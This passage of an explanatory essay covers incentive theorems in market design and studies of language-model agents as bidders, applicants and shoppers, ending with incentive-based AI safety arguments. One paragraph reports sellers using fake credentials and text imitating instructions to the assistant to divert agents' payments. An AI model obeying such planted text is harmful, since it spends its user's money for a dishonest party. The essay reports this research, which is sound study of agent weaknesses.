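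Replacing the feasibility checker, which Leyton-Brown's group had spent several years developing, with the best off-the-shelf program raised average cost and value loss by 22% to 45%. The custom program did better in every pair of simulations, under both models. Giving it an hour per round, instead of a minute per station, changed the results by about 1%. The researchers were evaluating their own software, and they ran its competitors on default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. But they published their simulator's code, and they were willing to criticize the auction's design, as they did with its target-setting procedure.

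### Truthful and short-sighted bidders

Every simulated station belonged to a separate owner and bid truthfully. When it had several options, it chose the most profitable one at current prices, regardless of what might happen in later rounds. Newman and colleagues defend this by arguing that many real bidders were unsophisticated, and say they knew of no more realistic rule that would fit all bidders.

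The assumption is easiest to accept in the UHF-only simulations, where the theorem implies that a single-station owner should bid this way. The custom checker's advantage also appears in those simulations, so it does not depend on how stations bid for VHF channels. The saving from the VHF option is far less certain, because it depends entirely on how stations use that option, and nobody knows the best way to use it. The researchers varied the value of a VHF channel, but not how stations bid, and the saving stayed between 14% and 26% of the cost.

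Paired simulations also hold behaviour fixed when the rules change, but real owners can adapt. When an owner withholds one station, the clock price for its others freezes at a higher level, and each station's score multiplies that gain. A new scoring formula, for example, would therefore change which stations are worth withholding, but the simulated owners have only one station each and cannot respond. At the final target, the 13.5% that Doraszelski and colleagues attribute to withholding is about as large as several of the effects in the table.

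Using two value models does not solve this problem, because the bid model also assumes that stations bid truthfully. If an owner withheld a cheap station from the real auction, the model treats the station as worth more than its opening offer.

Tests with people would help, and some exist for the carriers' half of the auction. Gantner (2020), in *A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction*, compared the FCC's ascending clock with its older multiple-round format, first with automated bidders and then with people in a laboratory. The FCC had chosen the clock to save time, and it did need fewer rounds in the simulations, but in both settings it was less efficient and raised less revenue. It also discouraged straightforward bidding and could commit bidders to spending more than their budgets.

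Newman and colleagues knew of no comparable experiment on the stations' half of the auction. They thought a realistic one would be very difficult to run, since the real auction lasted months and had about a thousand participating stations.

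## Language models as bidders and applicants

The simulated stations in the incentive auction bid truthfully because researchers programmed them to. A language model instead receives a description of the auction in ordinary words and has to work out what to bid, much as a person does. If people use such models to bid or apply on their behalf, an incentive theorem will help predict what happens only if the models follow the strategy that the theorem shows is best.

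Strategy-proof mechanisms are convenient for testing language models because the best strategy is known from theory. The researcher assigns the model a value or a ranking, so any bid or list that differs from it departs from that strategy. A model can fail to find the strategy, which greater capability might fix. It can also find the strategy under one description of the rules but miss it under another that is equally accurate, and it is less clear that greater capability fixes this.

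### Weak models in sealed auctions and clocks

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which were old and fairly weak models by 2026. The researchers chose models that could follow the tasks but still made enough mistakes for a change in the rules or wording to have a visible effect.

In the auctions, each of three bidders had a random value between $0 and $49. They bid either in a sealed second-price auction or in a clock auction whose price rose in 50-cent steps. The table shows the average bid minus the bidder's value, in dollars.

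| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too little on average in the sealed auction, whereas people usually bid too much. Some bids were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value. Claude's small average error is a little misleading because its overbids and underbids partly cancel out. Its bids were about $2 from its value on average. The clock improved every model's average, especially where the sealed bids had been worst.

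For human bidders, part of the clock auction's advantage came from seeing rivals drop out. The models could not see this, so their improvement must have come from the format itself, in which bidders make a series of easy choices instead of working out one difficult number.

The second task was school choice by deferred acceptance, with four students and four schools that had one place each. The prompt gave each student their true ranking and the schools that most applicants seemed to favour. A student's best list is their true ranking regardless of popularity, but this information might tempt them to avoid a popular school. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of school pairs that a student put in the wrong order. It was 7.6% for Gemini, 5.8% for Claude, 2.6% for Gemma and 1.0% for GPT-4o. The average of 4.2% is about one wrongly ordered pair in every four lists.

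Deferred acceptance generally has no obviously strategy-proof version, but it does have one when the schools' priorities are similar enough, as they were here. The researchers therefore also ran such a version, which asks students, one at a time, whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. A student who answers yes gets the place immediately.

GPT-4o and Gemini answered all of these questions correctly, and Gemma made 3 mistakes in 210 decisions. Claude made 16 in 194, and in 13 of them it turned down its favourite school. The prompt may have encouraged this with its statement that a school a student refused would remain available, which was not always true. These error rates count single answers rather than pairs in a complete list, so they do not show whether the questions worked better than the lists.

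### Which explanations helped?

Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed bids and complete lists and added different pieces of text to the prompt. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Added text | Bid minus value | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| A tree of the possible outcomes | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| A reason why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
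| "What will the others do?" | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| "What do the others think you will do?" | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| "What if your first choice rejects you?" | Not tested | 7.8% |

(The questions are paraphrases.) The text that nearly eliminated ranking errors was only two sentences long. In it, students read that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate", and that a ranking determines the order in which schools consider them, not whether schools consider them. Ben's applications in our small market showed the same thing.

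Asking the models about other participants made their play worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models use their predictions about others to second-guess their own true rankings when they have not recognised that honesty is the best strategy. The effect varied a good deal between models. Gemma's ranking errors rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when the prompt asked what others expected of it, while Gemini's fell slightly.

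One prompt about rivals did help in the auctions, but it included a question that comes close to giving away the answer. The prompt described every bidder as rational and all of them as knowing this, and the question was whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would converge on.

The evidence for the two helpful auction texts is moderate. Each produced a statistically significant improvement when tested on its own, but neither improvement remained significant after correcting for all twenty texts the researchers tried in auctions. A stricter test that treats each model as a single observation also showed no significant effect, which is unsurprising with only four models.

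### Better bids without better explanations

Before each bid, the model wrote a short plan. Zhu and colleagues collected 21,990 of these plans and searched them for particular ideas, such as the correct payment rule. When a plan named an amount, the bid was almost always very close to it.

The most common plan in the sealed second-price auction was to bid a little below value to keep a profit. One of GPT-4o's plans began, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win." This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but GPT-4o seems to have applied it whatever the payment rule. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is 67% of the bidder's value in a first-price auction, 100% in a second-price auction and 200% in a third-price auction. GPT-4o bid 82%, 88% and 88%, respectively.

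The helpful texts changed the bids but not how the plans described the rules. Explaining why honesty is safe cut the average distance between bid and value from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans written after the explanation repeated it. The outcome tree cut the distance to $1.29, but the share of plans that mentioned the second-price rule stayed at 33%. By contrast, a prompt to consider the worst case for each bid raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43% but had no detectable effect on the bids.

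A designer who judged these texts by the models' explanations would therefore have kept the wrong one. The researchers identified ideas by keyword search, which is crude. A second language model classified a sample of the plans, and its classifications agreed only moderately with the keyword results. The second model also rarely found any explanation of why honesty was safe. None of this shows what computation produced the bids, and a model may use an idea without writing it down.

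### Can models stand in for people?

Roth wanted designers to test markets in laboratories before opening them. Language models would make such tests much cheaper if they made the same mistakes as people. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2026) compared five models with people in seven kinds of auction. Running more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o cost less than $400.

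The researchers lacked the individual bids from most of the human experiments and reconstructed them from published averages and percentages, so exact comparisons between people and models are unreliable. The table shows the average distance from the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. "Related" values have a component that all the bidders share.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
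|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 53.1% |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5% | 0.8% | No bids | Too few bids |

GPT-4o's errors differed in size from people's and were often in the opposite direction. In one human experiment with second-price auctions, 67% of bids were above value and 6% were below. In the same kind of auction, 81% of GPT-4o's wrong bids were too low. But mostly the same auctions were difficult for GPT-4o and for people. Among the five auctions with private values, the harder auction was the same for both in eight of the ten pairs. The order of difficulty for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash was also similar to people's.

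People bid at the last moment more often on eBay, where auctions closed at a fixed time, than in Amazon's early auctions, which had no fixed close. GPT-4o also reproduced this pattern. With a fixed close, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period, compared with 7% when late bids extended the auction.

Shah and colleagues conclude that designers can use such models to screen for which of two formats is likely to be harder for people, but not to predict how large people's mistakes will be or in which direction. Even the screening requires a suitable model. Llama-3-8B ranked the sealed auctions in the opposite order from people. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, made too few mistakes to give a useful ranking, so a model that bids better may be less suitable as a substitute for people.

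GPT-5-mini's accuracy also had limits. In the clock auctions, it stated the dominant strategy but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so the researchers recorded no bids. In auctions where the item was worth the same unknown amount to everyone, there is no dominant strategy, and bidders have to correct for the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini's error in these auctions was 30% under the first-price rule and 15% under the second-price rule, in samples of 30 bids.

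### More capable bidders

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two open models. The highest value was 90 and the next was 65. The older and smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had winning bids that ranged from 75 to 100, and only one was truthful. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time.

The right bidder won in all 60 auctions, so an auctioneer who checked only the winners would have seen no difference between the models. But the test was easy, because any bid well above 65 would win. Against a rival who valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have lost.

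This evidence is thin because it comes from one small auction and two models made by the same company. Such measurements can also easily go wrong. In the first run, Llama 4 Scout appeared less truthful because the researchers' program sometimes read the wrong number in its answer as the bid. They corrected the program and repeated the run.

Zhu and colleagues report a broader test in an appendix, with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description of the second-price auction, these models' bids differed from their values by 3 cents on average, so the texts that had helped the weaker models had nothing left to improve. More than half of GPT-5's plans argued formally that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, and 45% of the stronger models' plans explained why truthful bidding was safe, compared with 2.7% of the weaker models' plans.

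Much of the weaker models' trouble therefore came from failing to find the best strategy, which more capable models did find. But the second-price auction is one of the best-known examples in economics, so its solution appears often in the text models learn from.

### Applicants in five clearinghouses

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied matching with two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, the latter with extended reasoning switched off. Each market had five applicants and five places. The researchers used five sets of preferences and ran 100 trials for every combination of model, market and rules. Every agent knew everybody's preferences, which makes a profitable lie as easy as possible to find.

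They compared five ways of turning applicants' lists into a matching. Four appeared earlier: deferred acceptance, choosing in turn in a random order, the old Boston rule, and a modified deferred acceptance in which pupils waive priorities that don't help them but do block others. The fifth, top trading cycles, lets applicants exchange their priorities.

In our small market, each applicant points to the hospital she likes best, and each hospital points to the applicant it ranks highest. Ana points to Lake, Lake to Chloe, Chloe to City, and City to Ana. This closes a cycle, so Ana gets Lake and Chloe gets City. In effect, Ana has first claim on City, Chloe has first claim on Lake, and they swap. The remaining participants repeat the process, and Ben gets Hill. Honesty is a dominant strategy for applicants under this procedure, though in other markets the result may be unstable.

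The table shows how often applicants submitted their true rankings. The human figures come from earlier experiments. The first two rows cover only the two sets of preferences for which Hoshino and colleagues had a direct human comparison, with the instructions from that human experiment.

| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
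| Modified deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |

The models were more truthful than people under deferred acceptance. Unlike people, they were also more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the modified rule, as the theorem suggests.

The agents also misreported frequently under the Boston rule, where lying can help an applicant, and in several cases it got them a better place. Under the modified rule, lying often left them worse off. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rule or reasoned too elaborately about it.

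Top trading cycles is the exception to this fairly reassuring pattern. Gemini was usually less truthful under it than under the modified rule, even though top trading cycles is strategy-proof and the modified rule is not. GPT-5.2 was usually more truthful under top trading cycles than under the modified rule, but less so than under deferred acceptance. Top trading cycles is harder to follow than choosing in turn, which may explain the mistakes.

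Familiarity may also contribute to the differences. The agents sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. An agent that recalls the theorem does not have to work out the best list, but it may do less well with a mechanism that nobody has written about. Top trading cycles also has a large literature, so familiarity can't be the only reason.

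### Letting the agents negotiate

Hoshino and colleagues also let the agents arrange their own matches, exchanging one message each way per round for up to 30 rounds. In one version, a program paired applicants with places at random each round, and in the other, applicants chose whom to contact. The experiment allows a direct comparison with a clearinghouse under the same preferences.

In every setting, deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials, while negotiation with random pairing did so in at most 60%. Choosing in random order gave applicants an efficient result in at least 99% of trials, compared with at most 46% for negotiation with random pairing. A result is efficient for applicants if no reassignment could help one of them without hurting another.

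Random pairing is a considerable handicap, since an applicant meets any particular employer only about once in five rounds. Agents who chose their own contacts did better. In most settings, fewer than 70% of their matchings were stable, but in three settings 99% or 100% were. Every agent already knew everyone's preferences, so a lack of that information cannot explain the failures. Agents can evidently reach a stable matching by talking in some markets, but a clearinghouse produced one far more dependably.

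### Changes of wording

Hoshino and colleagues ran every market under three labels, describing the applicants as job seekers applying to companies, students applying to high schools, or parents applying to nurseries. The preferences and rules were the same, so in theory the labels should not have affected the results. But truthful reporting was 3.8 percentage points less common in the job market than in the high-school market, and efficient results were 6.6 points less common. The high-school and nursery markets barely differed on either measure.

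Most of the effect came from GPT-5.2. Under top trading cycles, applicants in some job-market settings got an efficient result in fewer than half the trials, although honest lists would have produced one every time. The word "job" may call up advice about being strategic, but the experiment did not test this, or whether the effect would persist with GPT-5.2's extended reasoning switched on.

Instructions about character had larger effects on the weaker models. Zhu and colleagues told some bidders that they disliked risk and would pay only $4 for an even chance of winning $10. Honest bidding is best in a second-price auction whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, but the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71. In the school task, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 4.2% to about 19%. Someone who tells an agent to be careful with their money could unintentionally cause the same mistake.

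One of the stronger models failed in a more surprising way. In the standard instructions, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an equivalent version, the highest bid by any other player is called the "price to win", and a bidder who bids more than this wins the item and pays that price. This version uses the menu approach that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas developed for people.

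Claude Sonnet 5 bid exactly its value under the standard wording, but under the new wording its bids differed from its value by $8.70 on average. Zhu and colleagues found 145 plans, most of them written under the new wording, in which the model correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction and then wrongly applied it to this auction. With three bidders, that equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value, which was about $8 too low on average.

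Gemini 2.5 Flash's error also rose, from 12 cents to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Some models can therefore handle the change, and later ones may all do so. But Sonnet 5 went wrong because it misidentified the auction, not because it lacked mathematical ability, since its derivation was sound. Nobody could have foreseen this mistake from its perfect record under the standard wording.

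Such a mistake could also spread further than a person's. About 40% of the weaker models' plans for sealed second-price auctions exactly duplicated another plan that the same model wrote when given the same value and instructions. Bidders who all use one model may make the same error at once, whereas people tend to misread a rule in different ways.

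## AI agents in open marketplaces

A theorem establishes the best bid in a second-price auction, so a researcher can mark a bid right or wrong. Researchers have no such standard for most trade. A customer who needs a plumber, for example, has to decide whom to call, what to ask, whether to haggle and when to stop looking, and the best choice depends on what other people do. Researchers who put AI agents into markets like this instead judge them by outcomes such as how much customers gain or how close prices come to the level where supply equals demand.

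### Restaurants, contractors and their customers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. Each customer has an assistant agent that can search a directory, send messages to businesses and pay for an offer. Each restaurant or building contractor has a service agent that answers questions and proposes a price. In the larger version, 100 customers shop among 300 businesses.

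A customer might want two particular dishes and outdoor seating. Her gain from a purchase is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything she asked for and 0 otherwise, and *V* is twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $18 gives her a gain of $22. One that charges $15 but has no outdoor seating leaves her $15 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains over all customers.

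Because the researchers wrote the menus, they could calculate the highest possible welfare. They also compared the agents with three simple shopping rules. The first picks at random among businesses that sell the right items, the second picks the cheapest of those, and the third picks at random among businesses that also have the right amenities.

When the directory gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. But the directory did most of the search by discarding 297 of the 300 businesses. When assistants had to write their own queries and page through the results, the leading companies' models still beat the first two rules. The second rule already includes every price and lacks only the amenities, so the models' conversations with businesses had some value.

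When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to a hundred, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and did no better. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads an assistant into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which makes it more likely that one of them will make the first offer.

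### The advantage of replying first

Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which typically gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some settings. The order of search results made little difference to the stronger models.

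These rates do not measure a loss, because a customer loses nothing when an assistant takes the first of several equally good offers. Customers are harmed when sellers learn to compete on speed. Suppose one taqueria charges $12 and replies in five seconds, while another charges $16 and replies in one. An assistant that takes the first acceptable offer pays $16. The cheaper restaurant would gain nothing by cutting its price to $10, since the assistant has paid before the offer arrives, but it could win the sale with a faster computer. Sellers would then spend their money on faster replies instead of lower prices or better food.

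The doctors' market had a similar problem when hospitals competed to make offers earlier, and the remedy there might work here. Deferred acceptance holds offers until no more are coming, so nobody gains by being quick. A marketplace could collect proposals for a minute and deliver them together in random order. This would remove the sellers' reason to race, though an assistant that still picked the first offer listed would be choosing at random. Bansal and colleagues did not test such a rule.

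The experiments tested whether businesses could win customers by deception, using false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors and text that imitates instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often diverted all of these models' payments to the dishonest business. Designers of a marketplace open to any agent have to plan for the weak ones too, because dishonest sellers can profit by fooling them.

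### The double auction

Stock exchanges and many commodity and electricity markets use a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. At any moment there is a highest standing bid to buy and a lowest standing offer to sell. A newcomer can improve on one of these prices or accept the other side's price, which triggers a trade immediately.

In 1962 Vernon Smith, who later helped invent package auctions, published experiments in which he gave each buyer a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. Suppose there are 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and each group's limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so supply equals demand. If those twelve trade, their combined gain is $7.50, the largest total possible.

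Nobody in the room knows that $2.00 is the right price. The standard theory shows that trading at that price would be efficient, but it assumes the market is already in equilibrium and does not explain how people who know only their own price limits would get it there. Smith found that they did so within a few rounds of trading. Exchanges did not have to wait for theorists to explain this result.

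An experimental result like this holds for the kind of traders who took part. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) therefore repeats the experiment with language models, using the limits above. The researchers repeated each five-round market ten times per model. The table gives the averages next to Smith's results with people. Dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00, and efficiency is the share of the possible $7.50 that traders gained.

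| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | $2.03 | 6 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | $2.13 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | $1.82 | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | $2.24 | 4.1 | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini showed the steady decline in price dispersion that Smith saw in people, and even its prices remained about three times as scattered as theirs. In GPT-5.4's worst round, traders gained $2.70 of the $7.50 available, or 36%.

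The main cause was a habit of improving prices by one cent at a time. If the highest bid is $1.50 and the lowest offer is $3.00, closing the gap this way takes about 150 turns, and a round had only 300. GPT-5.4 traders usually waited until the gap had almost vanished before accepting a price, so many rounds ended before all the profitable trades were made. Gemini 3.1 Pro traders accepted prices when the gap was still about 50 cents. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but point out that a market is inefficient until its prices settle.

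The smallest model did best, which is odd, and the experiment was not designed to test the effect of size. But holding out for another cent can make sense for a single trader and still be costly when everyone does it. In a second-price auction, a model that plays its best strategy also helps produce the efficient result, but no theorem guarantees this in a double auction for a trader who only wants the best price.

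An earlier replication in 2024, with older models and somewhat different trading rules, found no convergence. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, report a related failure in repeated double auctions in which neighbours trade electricity. When language models did all the bidding, sellers pushed prices further and further above equilibrium, and prices had not settled when the experiment ended.

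These results make it harder for competition authorities to infer collusion from high prices. Among human traders, high prices can be a sign of collusion because competition would normally bring them down. If markets of language models fail to reach the competitive price even without collusion, high prices there are much weaker evidence of it.

### Trials with real goods

Simulated customers do not eat the food or notice that they have bought the wrong thing. Anthropic ran two trials in which somebody did.

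In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase it lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs switched to newer models, supplied better tools for research and stock control, and required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare. The effects of these changes cannot be separated because they were made together, but Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective.

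A second agent, added as a chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids it.

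Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used AI agents as both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without further human involvement. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

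That market used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. The company ran three more markets with the same people and goods, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

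Nobody carried out the deals in the mixed markets, although participants did not know which market was real until afterwards. They also did not notice the difference in quality, rating the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. If customers can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they have no reason to switch to a better one, so competition between agents will not correct the problem. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

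The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and the company gave each of them $100 to spend. Businesses dealing with strangers would have more to gain by exploiting weak agents.

### Which findings have lasted?

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, six months after the Magentic paper, tests a newer generation of models. A buyer's agent bargains with a seller's agent over one product, and each side has a private price limit. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, the buyer's agent scores 1 for a price of $60, 0.05 for $98 and 0 for $100. A separate score measures whether the agent bargained competently, for example by making counteroffers before conceding.

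The older GPT-4.1 scored badly on both bargaining and price in 95% of these tasks. The newer GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained competently but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of them. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, and the sellers captured almost all of the gain. Telling GPT-5.4 to fight for the user raised its price score by only 0.12.

GPT-5.4 conceded nearly everything in Microsoft's bargaining test, yet it held out for the last cent in the double auction. One habit may explain both results. The seller always spoke first in Microsoft's test, and in the double auction, GPT-5.4 traders almost always began at their own limit when the other side had opened, which gave away all their profit. Even so, nobody could have predicted the stalled auction from the bargaining scores, or the reverse.

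The evidence on order effects is mixed. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between hotels and found that five picked the first-listed option 88% to 100% of the time, whatever the hotels were like. All five were small or old, and the other 23 responded to the hotels themselves. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study of AI shoppers, found a strong bias towards options that came first. Both studies showed agents a set of options to compare. In the Magentic test, by contrast, an assistant could buy before the second offer arrived, so the hotel results do not show whether newer models would wait.

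Other traits vary so much between models that it is hard to generalize. Kireyev estimated how much each model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review score, at a typical room price of $250. The estimates were $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano. A travel company that switched to a cheaper model would also unintentionally change which hotels its customers stayed in.

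### What a simulated market can establish

Even simulations in which programmed traders follow fixed rules are hard to reproduce in detail. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild one such simulation, a well-known model of fast and slow trading. The new version reproduced most of the original's comparisons, such as which setting did better on a given measure, but the sizes of the effects did not match whenever traders received information with a delay.

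The same caution applies even more to language models, because their developers replace them every few months. The figure of 10 to 30 times describes a group of models from 2025, and designers should not use it to forecast how later models will behave. It still shows that capable agents can behave this way, so a marketplace that rewards the fastest reply is taking a risk. A rule that removes the reward protects customers whether or not the next model has the bias.

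Simulations can also compare two rules using the same agents, as researchers did for the incentive auction. Microsoft published its marketplace, Struski's team published its trading software, and Kireyev published the hotel choices, so others can repeat the tests on each new model. Of these markets, only the double auctions let agents learn from one visit to the next, by showing traders the history of earlier rounds. A bias may do more harm when sellers have had months to exploit it than it does in a single simulated day.

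So far, designers have mostly responded by changing the agents and their working procedures rather than the rules of the market. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that training an assistant to be helpful and agreeable also makes it a poor negotiator. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that leads to good results, to train a small model on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling tasks. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price in 3% of negotiations before training and 78% afterwards. A single version trained on all six tasks averaged 0.627 on the researchers' scale, slightly above the much larger GPT-5.2 at 0.613.

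An agent that bargains better helps its user, but much of the gain comes from the other side. If both sides train their agents to hold out for better terms, a market could begin to stall, as GPT-5.4's double auctions did. Marketplace operators would then need to repeat tests they had run with more accommodating agents. Training in one kind of negotiation helped with others that had a similar structure but not with those that worked differently, so if an operator changes the rules, agents trained under the old ones may lose their advantage.

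## How much weight an incentive theorem can bear in a safety argument

None of the theorems behind these markets turned out to be false. When a market surprised its designers, it had violated one of the theorem's assumptions. The table lists the main cases.

| Market | What theory established | Assumption that failed | What exposed the failure | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British clearinghouses | An unstable matching gives some pair a reason to bypass it | Participants act on that reason | Field record, then experiments | 2 of 6 unstable schemes survived |
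| American residency match | A stable matching exists, and honesty is dominant for applicants | Each applicant wants one job, whatever job anyone else gets | Counterexamples, then reruns of past matches | At most 9 applicants a year could gain by misreporting under the new algorithm |
| Scholarships and tuition waivers | Honesty is dominant for applicants | Applicants recognise this | Real lists with unmistakable errors | 19.5% of the Israeli lists examined; costly for 1.4% to 2.1% of Hungarian applicants |
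| FCC auctions from 1994 | Open bidding helps bidders who are unsure what a licence is worth | Bidders value each licence separately | Laboratory auctions | Efficiency of 77% to 81% with complements, 97% without |
| New Zealand spectrum | Honest bidding is dominant in each sale | A licence's value does not depend on the other sales | Published results | NZ$36 million raised, against a projected NZ$250 million |
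| Incentive auction | Honesty is obviously dominant for the owner of one station | Each owner has one station | Simulations with estimated values | Payments 13.5% higher at the final target if owners withheld stations |
| Language models in a second-price auction | Honest bidding is dominant | The bidder recognises the auction | Reworded instructions | Claude Sonnet 5's bids went from exact to $8.70 off |
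| Language models in a double auction | Trade at the equilibrium price is efficient | Traders reach that price | Experiments | GPT-5.4 traders made 67% of the possible gain |

When an assumption fails, the effect can be as small as a handful of doctors among more than 20,000 or as large as most of a government's expected revenue, although the lack of a reserve price also contributed to New Zealand's shortfall. A designer could not have predicted from the proofs which to expect. In Britain the failed assumption even helped the designers, because two schemes that should have collapsed lasted.

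### From a theorem to a deployed system

A safety argument uses structured claims, reasoning and evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Some researchers want such arguments for AI to rely heavily on incentives. *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, proposes rules that make compliance each AI agent's dominant strategy. An institution subtracts a penalty *S* from the agent's payoff *u*, so an action *a* is worth *u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*). Suppose breaking a rule raises an agent's payoff by 10, and the penalty is 100 if the institution detects it. The agent then has a higher expected payoff from complying whenever the chance of detection is above 10%.

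That calculation is easy to check. To conclude that real agents will comply, we also need five premises, each of which failed or came under strain in at least one market.

1. **The system implements the model.** The software, the contracts and the people running the system follow the rules that the theorem describes. A seller who reads the sealed bids and slips in a false one breaks this premise.
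2. **Participants want what the model assumes.** A phone company that would like its rival to pay more does not fit a model in which bidders care only about their own purchases and payments.
3. **Participants have only the actions in the model.** Bidders have entered auctions under two names, and investors bought extra television stations before the incentive auction opened.
4. **Participants find the best strategy and follow it.** Many medical students did not, even in a game with gift cards.
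5. **All of this stays true.** The residency match leaves little room for gaming because applicants' lists are short, and cheaper interviews could lengthen them.

These premises are about the whole system, which may combine several parts that each have their own guarantee. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on impossibility results in AI, no existing framework combines such guarantees into one for the deployed system. Roth gives the example of California's electricity market, where economists helped design only some parts and others stayed under regulation. Unregulated wholesale prices rose far above the regulated prices that utilities could charge their customers, and the utilities came close to bankruptcy.

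### Five premises at 95% each

Suppose the theorem is certain and the evidence makes each of the five premises 95% likely. If they are independent, the probability that all five hold is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

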